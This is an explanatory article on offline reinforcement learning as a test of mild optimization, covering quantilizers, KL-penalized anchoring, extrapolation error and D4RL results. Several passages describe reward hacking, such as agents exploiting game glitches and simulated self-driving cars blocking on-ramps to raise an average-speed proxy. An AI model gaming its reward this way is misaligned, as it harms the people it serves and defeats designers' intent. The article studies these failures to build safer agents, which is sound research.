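# Offline reinforcement learning as a test of mild optimization

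## What are offline reinforcement learning and mild optimization, and why compare them?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from a fixed record of past behavior, without trying anything out during training. Mild optimization is an aim in AI safety research to build agents that pursue their objectives only to a limited degree, so that they are unlikely to settle on extreme solutions. Offline reinforcement learning suits hospitals and robotics laboratories, which have large records but often cannot run experiments. Safety researchers are interested in mild optimization because they worry that the objective they write down will be wrong. Researchers in both fields have arrived at much the same design, an optimizer that stays close to some reference behavior, and those in offline reinforcement learning have experimented with it for years.

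### Learning by trial

A simulated robot called the hopper can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, and it moves in a vertical plane and has to hop forward. The *Hopper* documentation from the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the simulation, gives the details. At each step the agent receives a *state*, eleven numbers that give the height of the torso, the angles of the body parts and their velocities. It responds with an *action*, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the three joints. The simulator then gives it a *reward*, which is one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode ends when the torso sinks below 0.7 meters or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, or otherwise after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time.

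A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards a little. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and many algorithms do so by way of a *value function*, Q(s, a): the return to expect if the hopper takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. This function obeys a recursion,

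Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy picks there. The value of a torque now is the reward it earns at once plus the value of wherever it leads. An algorithm can therefore improve its estimates one step at a time, without waiting for whole episodes to finish, and an accurate Q makes acting easy, since the agent need only pick the highest-valued action in each state.

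### Learning from a record

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent alternates between acting and updating its estimates. In the offline setting, someone has already collected a *dataset* of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the algorithm must produce the best policy it can from those alone. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as an example. The states are symptoms and test results, the actions are treatments, and the data are the histories of real patients. Nobody would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients, so the algorithm may have only these histories to learn from.

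The policy that generated the data is called the *behavior policy*. The broader term *reference policy* covers any policy that an agent must stay close to, whatever the reason.

The simplest way to use a dataset is to ignore its rewards and imitate its actions. In this method, called *behavior cloning*, a network learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a picture. A clone of a mediocre hopper will also be mediocre, and it may be worse than the original because small mistakes compound. Levine and colleagues restate a known result for the favorable case where every recorded state carries the optimal action. If the clone errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the clone can instead collect new states by acting, and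 receive the right action for each, the bound grows only as Hε. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 100,000, the bounds are ten mistakes and a hundredth of a mistake, leaving aside a constant. The extra factor of H arises because a single slip can put the robot in a posture that the data do not contain, where the low error rate no longer holds and the clone may go on making mistakes until the episode ends.

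To do better than its data, an agent has to act differently from them, so it has to answer what Levine and colleagues call "what if" questions. Suppose the estimated Q is too high for a violent push of the foot in some posture, and the dataset contains no such push. An agent that learns by trial will make the push, fall over, and lower its estimate, but an offline agent never makes the push. It updates its value estimates only at the actions in the dataset, as *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, so nothing corrects the mistake, and the recursion passes it back to the states that lead there. Optimization makes the problem worse because it favors actions with high estimates, which tend to be those whose values are most inflated. Researchers call this extrapolation error.

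The damage can be severe. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns a value function and a policy together, on the hopper in both ways. When SAC could gather its own experience, it reached an average return of 3,234.3. When it had only a million transitions from a partly trained policy, it reached 5.7, which means the robot fell almost at once. Behavior cloning, which ignores the reward, reached 923.5 on the same transitions. These are averages over three runs with mostly default settings, and careful tuning might narrow the gap somewhat.

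### When the reward is wrong

The reward in the hopper example matched what the researchers wanted, which was for the hopper to hop forward. Research on mild optimization starts from cases where the reward is wrong. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a system instructed to make exactly 1,000 paperclips. The system might use every resource within reach to make sure of the count. The agenda also describes a learner rewarded according to its score in a video game. If the game has a glitch that yields enormous scores, a good enough learner will find the glitch and stop playing the game. A weaker learner would have kept playing, so greater skill can make the outcome worse by the designers' standard.

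The natural remedy, telling the system to stop once its result is good enough, may not work, as Taylor and colleagues explain. If the target is a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan the system considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan would meet the target. A threshold on the score does not distinguish ordinary plans from drastic ones. Something else has to distinguish them, and a reference policy is one candidate. The quantilizer, for instance, is an agent that picks at random among the better-scoring actions of a reference distribution.

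The worry can be put more exactly with two terms. The *true reward* is what the designers care about, and the *proxy reward* is what they train the agent on. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than that base policy:

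J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where R is the true reward and J is the expected return. The definition asks nothing of the proxy in places where the base policy never goes. There the two rewards may differ by any amount.

Their traffic example shows how this happens. A few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers, and the designers want to reduce total commuting time. They choose average speed as the proxy because, under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. An agent that optimizes average speed learns to park its cars across the on-ramps. Highway traffic then flows freely while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward falls from about −2,280 under a standard model of human driving to about −57,380. Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so no record of their driving would have exposed the flaw in the proxy.

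Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this pattern extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure. Optimization pushes the agent out of the range where the correlation held, often with little warning, because a weaker optimizer would have stayed inside that range and looked fine. They distinguish this from a milder effect, regressional Goodhart, in which the highest of many noisy estimates is, on average, too high. For example, a basketball team chosen for height alone will play less well than its height suggests.

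### Two kinds of error

An agent can therefore go wrong by misjudging an action's value under the right reward, or by acting on the wrong reward even though it judges values correctly. The hopper makes the first mistake when it expects a violent leap to carry it forward but falls. For the second, suppose the designers want the robot to carry a glass of water, but the reward still depends only on speed and staying upright. The leap then earns the high reward the agent expected, but it spills the water.

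More data helps when the agent's estimates are wrong, because once the dataset includes enough violent leaps, the agent learns that they end in a fall. It doesn't fix a wrong reward, since every new transition carries the same faulty label, and better estimates may only bring the agent to the spilled water sooner. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same distinction, attributing the problem in offline reinforcement learning to a lack of coverage in the data and reward hacking to a misspecified reward. They call the resemblance between their method and offline methods superficial.

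That seems a little too quick. In both cases the agent acts on a number that overstates what an action is worth, optimization favors the actions where the overstatement is largest, and the reference policy rarely takes many of those actions. If the recorded hoppers moved gently, an agent that stays close to their behavior avoids both the leap that would make it fall and the leap that would spill the water. Preventing the spill also requires the reference policy to be good by the true reward. Recordings of reckless hoppers would be adequate for estimating the value of leaps but useless for protecting the glass.

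### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the experimental evidence comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. The tasks include mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen, traffic control and driving, but the best known use simulated bodies called the hopper, the half-cheetah and the walker. The datasets for these three bodies are graded by the skill of the policy that produced them. The scores below are for the hopper.

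| Grade | Source of the data | Transitions | Behavior cloning | SAC trained offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A randomly initialized policy | 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Medium | A SAC policy stopped partway through training | 1,000,000 | 29.0 | 0.8 |
| Medium-replay | Everything recorded while training up to the medium level | 200,920 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Medium-expert | Equal parts expert and weaker data | 2,000,000 | 111.9 | 1.6 |
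| Expert | Expert episodes only | – | – | – |

Fu and colleagues report no hopper scores for the expert grade, though later work such as *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes it. The scores follow a formula that makes different tasks comparable:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A random policy scores 0, and an expert scores 100. The hopper's expert is a SAC agent trained by trial and error, with a return of 3,234.3, so the clone's return of 923.5 on medium data becomes a score of 29.0. Scores can exceed 100, as the clone's 111.9 on medium-expert data shows. Unconstrained SAC beats the clone only on random data, where there is little worth imitating.

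D4RL scores a policy by the same reward that its datasets record, so the proxy reward and the true reward are identical in a standard run. A high score shows that a method works despite missing data, but it doesn't directly show how well the method works when the reward is wrong. To test this directly, an experimenter has to train the policy on a deliberately corrupted reward and score it by the original.

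The choice of dataset also matters. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) still describe D4RL as the default benchmark, but its original data depend on software that nobody maintains, and they have regenerated many of its tasks. They also released new hopper datasets at three skill levels. On these, behavior cloning averages 95.4, and the other five methods they tried average between 94.5 and 96.1. (These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because 100 is set by Minari's own expert data.) When imitation alone does this well, an experiment reveals little about what optimizing near a reference adds or risks.

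Taylor and colleagues had a more direct test in mind, in which a designer seeds games with exploitable bugs and checks whether an agent can score well without exploiting them. Offline reinforcement learning was not built as that test, but like mild optimization, it holds an optimizer near a reference. It has done so in thousands of runs, across many methods that vary in how tightly they hold the optimizer to the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether offline algorithms might prevent reward hacking. What can we learn about mild optimization from these runs?

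## What do quantilizers and imitation-anchored agents guarantee?

These runs can test mild optimization only if its proponents have made claims that a run could contradict. The most precise claims concern the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015 and presented the next year at the AAAI conference's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues called it a promising direction. They also said that many AI systems are already mild optimizers, simply because they lack the resources and skill to optimize harder. That safeguard disappears as systems improve, so a better one has to work however well the agent optimizes.

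### The quantilizer

A quantilizer needs a reference distribution over actions and a way to score them. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, the reference might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The agent is then a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

Write β(a) for the reference probability of action a, and U(a) for its expected proxy reward. Pick a number q between 0 and 1, rank the actions from the highest U to the lowest, and go down the ranking until their reference probabilities add up to at least q. Call the action where this happens the boundary action, b. The q-quantilizer then chooses as follows:

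- π_q(a) = β(a)/q for every action a above b
- π_q(b) = 1 − Σ β(a)/q, summing over the actions above b
- π_q(a) = 0 for every action a below b

Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives this definition and allows any order among tied actions. At q = 1 the quantilizer follows the reference. As q approaches 0, it settles on the best-scoring action that the reference ever takes.

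Suppose the hopper with the glass of water, from the earlier example, picks one gait for the whole episode. A gait's *hidden cost* is the amount by which the proxy reward overstates the gait's true value, here because the water spills. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Gait | Reference | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
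| Brisk hop | 34.9% | 2 | 0 | 49% |
| Long hop | 5% | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Violent leap | 0.1% | 4 | 100 | 1% |

The leap and the long hop rank above the boundary, so each becomes ten times as likely as under the reference. The brisk hop is the boundary action and gets the remaining 49% of the probability.

### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the cost of action a. The designers don't know c and assume only that it is never negative. Taylor's bound then follows in two steps.

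The first step is to show that π_q(a) ≤ β(a)/q for every action a. The two sides are equal for actions above the boundary, and the left side is zero for actions below it. The reference probabilities of the boundary action b and all actions above it add up to at least q, so they add up to at least 1 when divided by q. Therefore β(b)/q is at least as large as the probability left over for b.

The second step is to multiply both sides by c(a), which preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative, and to add up over all actions:

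Σ π_q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ β(a) c(a).

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference. The factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the reference's expected hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. The proof does not depend on how the agent computes U, so the bound still holds with a more capable scorer.

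For the hopper, the reference has an expected hidden cost of 0.1, and the bound turns out to be exact:

| Agent | Chance of a leap | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (q = 1) | 0.1% | 1.45 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.90 | 0.2 | 1.70 |
| q = 0.1 | 1% | 2.52 | 1 | 1.52 |
| q = 0.01 | 10% | 3.10 | 10 | −6.90 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 4.00 | 100 | −96.00 |

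The bound covers even plans that nobody anticipated. A standard objection to agents that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the job, because a maximizer would certainly meet their target. If the reference would do this one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most one time in 100,000.

How reassuring this guarantee is depends on the reference. A tenfold increase in risk may be acceptable if the reference causes a disaster one time in a million, but not if it causes one in fifty. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. MIRI lists as a weak point of quantilizers the case where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. If a reference does a lot of unmeasured harm and an equal amount of unmeasured good, its average looks harmless, but a quantilizer may keep the harm and drop the good. Carey proves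 that if the unmeasured part can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

### Why quantilize rather than do something else?

Other rules also limit hidden cost, but none gets more proxy reward than a quantilizer for the same worst-case limit. In the worst case, an adversary sees the agent's policy and chooses the costs, subject only to the reference's expected cost being k. The adversary does the most harm by putting all the cost on the action with the highest *density ratio*, π(a)/β(a). If that ratio is t, the agent's expected hidden cost is t · k, so limiting the worst case is equivalent to capping the density ratio.

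With the cap set at 1/q, the agent can give each action a probability of at most β(a)/q. The q-quantilizer maximizes proxy reward within this limit by giving the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability as allowed, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

If the agent takes an action that the reference never takes, the density ratio is infinite and so is the possible loss. Carey points out that many methods that combine reward with imitation have this problem. When actions are continuous, like the hopper's torques, a reference spread over them gives each exact torque a probability of zero. An agent that always outputs the single torque with the best combined score therefore has no guarantee, even if that torque lies in the middle of the recorded ones.

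The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a different objection, that a quantilizer is more powerful than its reference only to the extent that it is more dangerous. By one estimate, a q-quantilizer is about as powerful as a perfect optimizer whose output must fit into log₂(1/q) bits. The objection is right in the worst case, because quantilizing can raise the probability of good and harmful actions by the same factor, 1/q. But the trade can still be worthwhile. For the hopper, going from q = 1 to q = 0.5 raises proxy reward by 0.45 and hidden cost by only 0.1, because good gaits are much more common than harmful ones near the top of the ranking. The objection holds when most of the top-ranked actions are harmful.

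Another objection in the post is the amount of computation required. The obvious way to quantilize is to draw samples from the reference and keep one that scores in the top fraction q, which takes about 1/q draws for each action. At q = 0.1 that is only about ten draws, but at one in a trillion it is about a trillion, which is impractical. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a discussion forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

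### Long interactions

The bound can fail badly when an agent makes many choices, as most agents do, and quantilizes each one separately. Suppose doctors prescribe two drugs independently, each to one patient in ten, and the drugs are harmless alone but fatal together. One patient in a hundred dies. If both drugs score well, an agent that 0.1-quantilizes each prescription gives both drugs to everybody, and the death rate rises a hundredfold. Over the hopper's 1,000 steps, even a cap of 2 on each step's density ratio would allow some sequences of torques to become 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely.

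There are two ways to restore the factor of 10 for the patients. The agent can treat the whole course of action as a single choice, although it must then rank every possible course, or the designers can assume more about where hidden harms arise. If each drug had its own side effects and these added up, quantilizing each prescription would keep the total harm within ten times that of the doctors.

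*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes assumptions of this kind about states. The agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, and in a few corrupt states the observed reward differs from the true one. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out in the shower and then gives the highest possible reading. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Its reference distribution is effectively uniform over states, and its cutoff is a reward level instead of a fraction q.

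Of the N states, at most m are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other and remain wherever it likes. High rewards are also common: for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the cutoff, and at most m of them are corrupt. Even if the corrupt ones are worthless, the agent's average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − m / ((1 − δ)N)).

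The best cutoff is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees a reward of (1 − √(m/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94 out of a possible 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent may get almost no reward under the same assumptions, because the corrupt state can be the one that looks best.

Everitt and colleagues tested this agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles and δ = 0.8, it averaged 0.765 in true reward. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, got stuck on the corrupt tile and averaged 0.009. With one good tile, the quantilizing agent averaged only 0.049. An agent that fit the definition would pick the good tile half the time and earn about 0.45, so the program evidently performed much worse than the agent in the theorem.

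They also cover worlds where the agent has to keep moving to earn its reward. There, the agent samples among policies that collect their rewards in separate sets of states, because many high-reward policies might draw their reward from the same corrupt state. The guarantee weakens as the agent spends more time traveling between rewarding states, and Everitt and colleagues consider the procedure unsuitable for practical use.

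Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, keeps the reference policy and works with any finite *Markov decision process*, an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let d_π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. Each state carries an unknown non-negative penalty, and the reference policy incurs at most η of it on average. The adversary again concentrates the penalty where it hurts most, in the state that the agent visits most often relative to the reference. The true reward that π can guarantee is therefore

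Σ d_π(s) R(s) − η · max d_π(s)/d_β(s),

where R(s) is the proxy reward in state s, the sum runs over all states, and the maximum is the highest ratio in any of them.

Kosoy finds the policy that maximizes this guarantee with a linear program whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies have to fit the environment's transition probabilities and be zero in any state the reference never visits. The guaranteed value also has to hold wherever the adversary puts the penalty. A computer can solve the program exactly in time polynomial in its size.

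Because the cap applies to visits to states, it does not compound from one step to the next, but this requires the penalty to depend only on the current state. A penalty for the fatal pair of drugs meets this requirement if the state records which drugs the patient has already taken, though the number of states then grows quickly. The program also assumes that the transition probabilities and the reference's visit frequencies are known, while an offline dataset provides only estimates of both.

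### Anchoring with a KL penalty

Few practitioners build quantilizers. A much more common design maximizes reward while penalizing the agent for departing from a reference policy, often one trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, describe it as standard for leading language models. The usual measure of departure is the *KL divergence*,

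KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)),

which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the agent's own policy, in units called nats. It is the amount of evidence that an observer can expect to get, from watching the agent act, that the agent rather than the reference is choosing. Over a long interaction the evidence from each step adds up.

The agent maximizes Σ π(a) U(a) − τ · KL(π‖β), where the *temperature* τ sets the strength of the anchor. The solution has a simple form. Since U(a) equals τ times the logarithm of exp(U(a)/τ), the two terms combine into

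−τ · Σ π(a) ln[ π(a) / (β(a) exp(U(a)/τ)) ].

Let Z be the sum of β(a) exp(U(a)/τ) over all actions, and define

π*(a) = β(a) exp(U(a)/τ) / Z.

Substituting this turns the objective into τ ln Z − τ · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. This policy is the reference policy with each action reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by the temperature.

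Designers can instead set a KL budget B and maximize reward within it. The optimal policy has the same form as with a KL penalty. If π* uses exactly B nats at some temperature, no other policy within the budget can earn more reward, because such a policy would also score higher on the penalized objective, which π* already maximizes.

At τ = 1, the KL-penalized agent chooses the violent leap 1.04% of the time, about as often as the 0.1-quantilizer. But its proxy reward is only 1.90, compared with the quantilizer's 2.52, which is consistent with the optimality result. The two agents differ more when a score is extreme. If a glitch raises the leap's proxy reward from 4 to 20, the quantilizer still leaps 1% of the time because it uses only the ranking of actions, while the KL-penalized agent leaps more than 99.99% of the time. If the proxy rewards of all actions lie within a range M, the KL-penalized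 agent's density ratio cannot exceed exp(M/τ), and a version of Taylor's bound still holds. Without such a limit, a high enough proxy reward outweighs any fixed penalty.

A KL budget holds up better against extreme scores but protects poorly against rare disasters. If the reference causes some disaster with probability ε, raising that probability to p uses about p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) nats of the budget when ε is tiny. For a disaster that the reference causes one time in a billion, a budget of one nat allows the agent to cause it about 6% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer can diverge from the reference by as much as ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but it causes the same disaster at most one time in a hundred million. A small KL divergence therefore does not establish that an agent is as safe as a quantilizer.

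### Four predictions

The theorems don't show whether these guarantees are useful in practice. The case for anchored agents also depends on four claims that experiments can test.

(a) *An anchored agent can improve usefully on its reference.* A quantilizer with q = 1 satisfies every bound above but is no better than imitation. Taylor and colleagues thought the main difficulty was that a random action from the top 1% of the reference has to be good enough to solve the task, while a random action from the whole reference has to be safe. The corresponding question in offline reinforcement learning is whether policies that stay close to their data clearly outperform behavior cloning.

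(b) *Its losses stay limited when the reward is wrong.* This is a theorem for quantilizers, but it holds only for the exact policy and non-negative hidden costs. A trained network only approximates that policy, and the usual anchors do not cap the density ratio. An experimenter can train such agents on a corrupted reward and check how far the true reward falls, as Carey did with quantilizers in three simulated games.

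(c) *An intermediate strength of anchoring beats both extremes.* The hopper does best at q = 0.5 among the settings in the table, but no theorem requires this. The weakest anchor works best if the proxy is perfect, and imitation works best if the proxy carries no information. On D4RL, where the proxy and true rewards coincide, an intermediate optimum would have to come from errors in the agent's value estimates. Finding one would support the prediction that intermediate anchoring works best, but wouldn't test it when the proxy reward is wrong.

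(d) *A reference learned from data is good enough.* All the bounds compare the agent with the reference it has, which is usually a model of the policy that people trust. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can be close to the model but far from the trusted policy. Suppose the trusted policy never takes a certain action, and the model, being uncertain, gives that action a small probability. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the trusted policy. An agent that optimizes a reward has an incentive to take such actions if they score well.

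## How do offline methods keep a policy close to its data?

The four predictions are about agents anchored to protect against a wrong reward. Designers of offline methods usually trusted the reward and anchored their agents to reduce extrapolation error, so any anchor that reduced this error was good enough. Some of their methods limit how far the agent's action probabilities can move from the reference policy, while others constrain only the value estimates.

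### How one overestimate spreads

Q-learning moves its estimate for each recorded action toward a target,

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over every possible action a′ in the next state, recorded or not, and so picks the value network's most inflated guess. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, coined the term extrapolation error for the result.

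A made-up example shows how the mistake grows. Suppose the hopper has only one posture and the dataset contains only one action, a gentle push that earns a reward of 1 and returns the hopper to the same posture. With a discount factor of 0.9, the push is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A leap would make the hopper fall and earn nothing, but the dataset contains no leaps, and the network's estimate for the leap rises and falls with its estimate for the push. The table gives the estimate for the push, starting from zero.

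| Updates | Maximum ignores the leap | Leap guessed at 2 above the push | Leap guessed at 20% above the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 27.9 | 574 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 28.0 | 27,485 |

When the guess is always 2 higher than the estimate for the push, the estimate for the push settles at 28, which is 18 too high. This error is nine times the original 2, and it affects the only action for which there are data. The growth factor is γ/(1 − γ), so it would be 99 at a discount factor of 0.99. When the guess is always 20% higher, each update multiplies the old estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the estimate grows without limit. In both cases the agent chooses to leap.

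*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the value error at a state and action is at most the new error from the latest update plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state. In its experiments, SAC trained on expert half-cheetah data produced enormous value estimates but negative returns. Larger expert datasets did not help, since experts seldom make the mistakes whose values need correcting.

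Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the cause by training two hopper agents with the same learning algorithm on the same growing dataset. Only one agent chose the actions that went into the dataset. The other, which could not test its own overestimates, did much worse in every trial.

Maximization can take an agent outside its data even before any error has spread. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, a 2025 paper that introduces a method called PARS, measures this. The experimenters trained a value network using only recorded actions, including in the update targets, and then looked for the action with the highest estimated value in each state. In the medium hopper data, recorded actions average 62% of the largest possible size, while the highest-valued actions average 95%. For a robot hand holding a pen, the figures are 84% and 99%.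 The paper attributes this to the way common neural networks extrapolate. They become nearly linear outside their data, so a value that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising. These figures show that the agent acts where it has no evidence, but not how much return it loses, because a large action isn't necessarily a bad one.

### Four types of constraint

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) divides the remedies into four types. Here β is the reference policy and ε is a limit the designer chooses.

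| Constraint | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Policies whose divergence from β is at most ε | A poor reference holds the agent back |
| Support | Actions with β(a\|s) > ε | It needs an accurate model of β |
| Sample | Actions that the dataset records in that state | It excludes better actions nearby |
| Neighborhood | Actions within a distance ε of a recorded one | Value estimates can diverge if ε is large |

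A density constraint applies to the finished policy. As Mao and colleagues define them, the other three constraints limit which actions a value update may consider, and a method may need a separate step to constrain the policy itself.

Suppose the reference policy takes the best action 1% of the time. A policy that always takes it has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so a tight density constraint forbids that policy. A support constraint with a threshold below 1% allows it, and so does a sample constraint if the action appears in the data.

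Mao and colleagues use a theorem to argue that density constraints are restrictive. If the KL divergence is at most 2ε, the agent's return can exceed the reference's by at most 2R√ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. However, this bound is too loose to be of much use in practical settings. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is higher than any achievable return unless the KL divergence is below 0.00005 nats. The case against density constraints therefore depends on experiments.

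### Density constraints

The most direct density constraint is a penalty. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put several earlier methods into one framework, BRAC. It is an *actor-critic* method, which trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). The actor maximizes

E[Q(s, a)] − α · D(π, β),

where D is a measure of divergence such as KL and α sets the strength of the anchor. In one version, the critic also subtracts α · D at the next state from its target. The agent then learns to avoid situations in which it would later have to depart from the data.

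A penalty reduces extrapolation error but does not eliminate it. In the invented case with the 20% error, a critic that averages over the agent's own actions converges to 12.2 instead of 10 if the agent leaps 10% of the time. The estimate still diverges if the agent leaps more than about 56% of the time. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that such divergence can occur under mild assumptions even when the policy update includes a penalty, and adds another penalty on the critic's slope to prevent it.

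Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the idea to one line of code. They started from TD3, a trial-and-error method that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, and had its actor maximize

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies this method, TD3+BC, as BRAC with squared error as the divergence. It matched more elaborate methods on D4RL in less than half their running time.

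A squared-error penalty can favor an action nobody recorded when the data contain several distinct ways of acting. If half the recorded torques in some posture are −0.8 and half are 0.8, the penalty is smallest at 0. Fujimoto and Gu argue that no divergence has a fundamental advantage for reducing extrapolation error. But the choice of divergence matters a great deal for limiting hidden cost, since a small KL divergence can still allow a rare disaster.

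They also found that average scores can hide failures. They ran each trained policy for ten episodes and compared its worst score with its average. TD3 trained by trial and error varied little, but every offline method they tested, including their own, TD3+BC, sometimes did far worse than its average. TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, so randomness in the policy cannot explain its bad episodes. They suspect that the policies reach states that the data do not cover, as happens with behavior cloning.

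Another way to stay near the reference is to imitate it selectively. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) introduces AWR, which weights each recorded action by exp(A(s, a)/τ) and trains a policy network to imitate the weighted data. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the amount by which the action's return exceeds the average from state s, and τ is a temperature. The result approximates the KL-penalized policy β(a) exp(U(a)/τ)/Z, with the advantage in place of the proxy reward U. In *PIQL*, Han, Afifi and Marot (2026) describe such methods as first finding the best policy within a KL limit and then fitting a network to it.

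*Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) replaces the smooth weights with a filter. Its method, CRR, compares each recorded action with the one that the current policy would take. As *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) writes the basic version, the policy minimizes

−log π(a|s) if Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)), and 0 otherwise.

If the critic overrates the policy's own action, CRR's filter discards good examples, but it never adds actions that aren't in the data. This limits how much CRR can improve on the recorded behavior, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) likens CRR to a smart form of behavior cloning. CRR also has an exponential version, and a related method, quantile filtered imitation learning, sets the cutoff at a chosen quantile of the reference policy's estimated values.

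### Support constraints

A density constraint ties the agent to the reference's habits. If the reference acts almost at random, Kumar and colleagues point out, the agent must do so too, even when the data are good enough to reveal a strong policy. A support constraint excludes only the actions that the reference rarely or never takes. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the *supported Bellman operator*, which replaces the usual value update with

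T_ε Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over actions a′ for which β(a′|s′) > ε.

In the invented hopper case, this operator excludes the leap and gives the push its correct value of 10. But it can also exclude the best action when that action is rare in the data. Let L(ε) be the largest change the restriction makes to a single update of the optimal values. The values under the supported operator then differ from the optimal ones by at most L(ε)/(1 − γ). A lower threshold reduces this loss but admits actions with less data. Kumar and colleagues derive a fuller bound with separate terms for the loss from excluding good actions and the error from admitting unfamiliar ones.

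The operator assumes that β is known. An offline agent has to estimate it, and the methods differ mainly in how they do so.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup propose BCQ, which trains a generative network to produce actions like those recorded in a given state. The agent samples n actions from this network, adjusts each by at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ is behavior cloning when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it approaches Q-learning as n grows and Φ covers the whole range of actions. They prove that, in a finite deterministic environment with data recorded as whole episodes, a simplified version does at least as well as the behavior policy from any recorded state.

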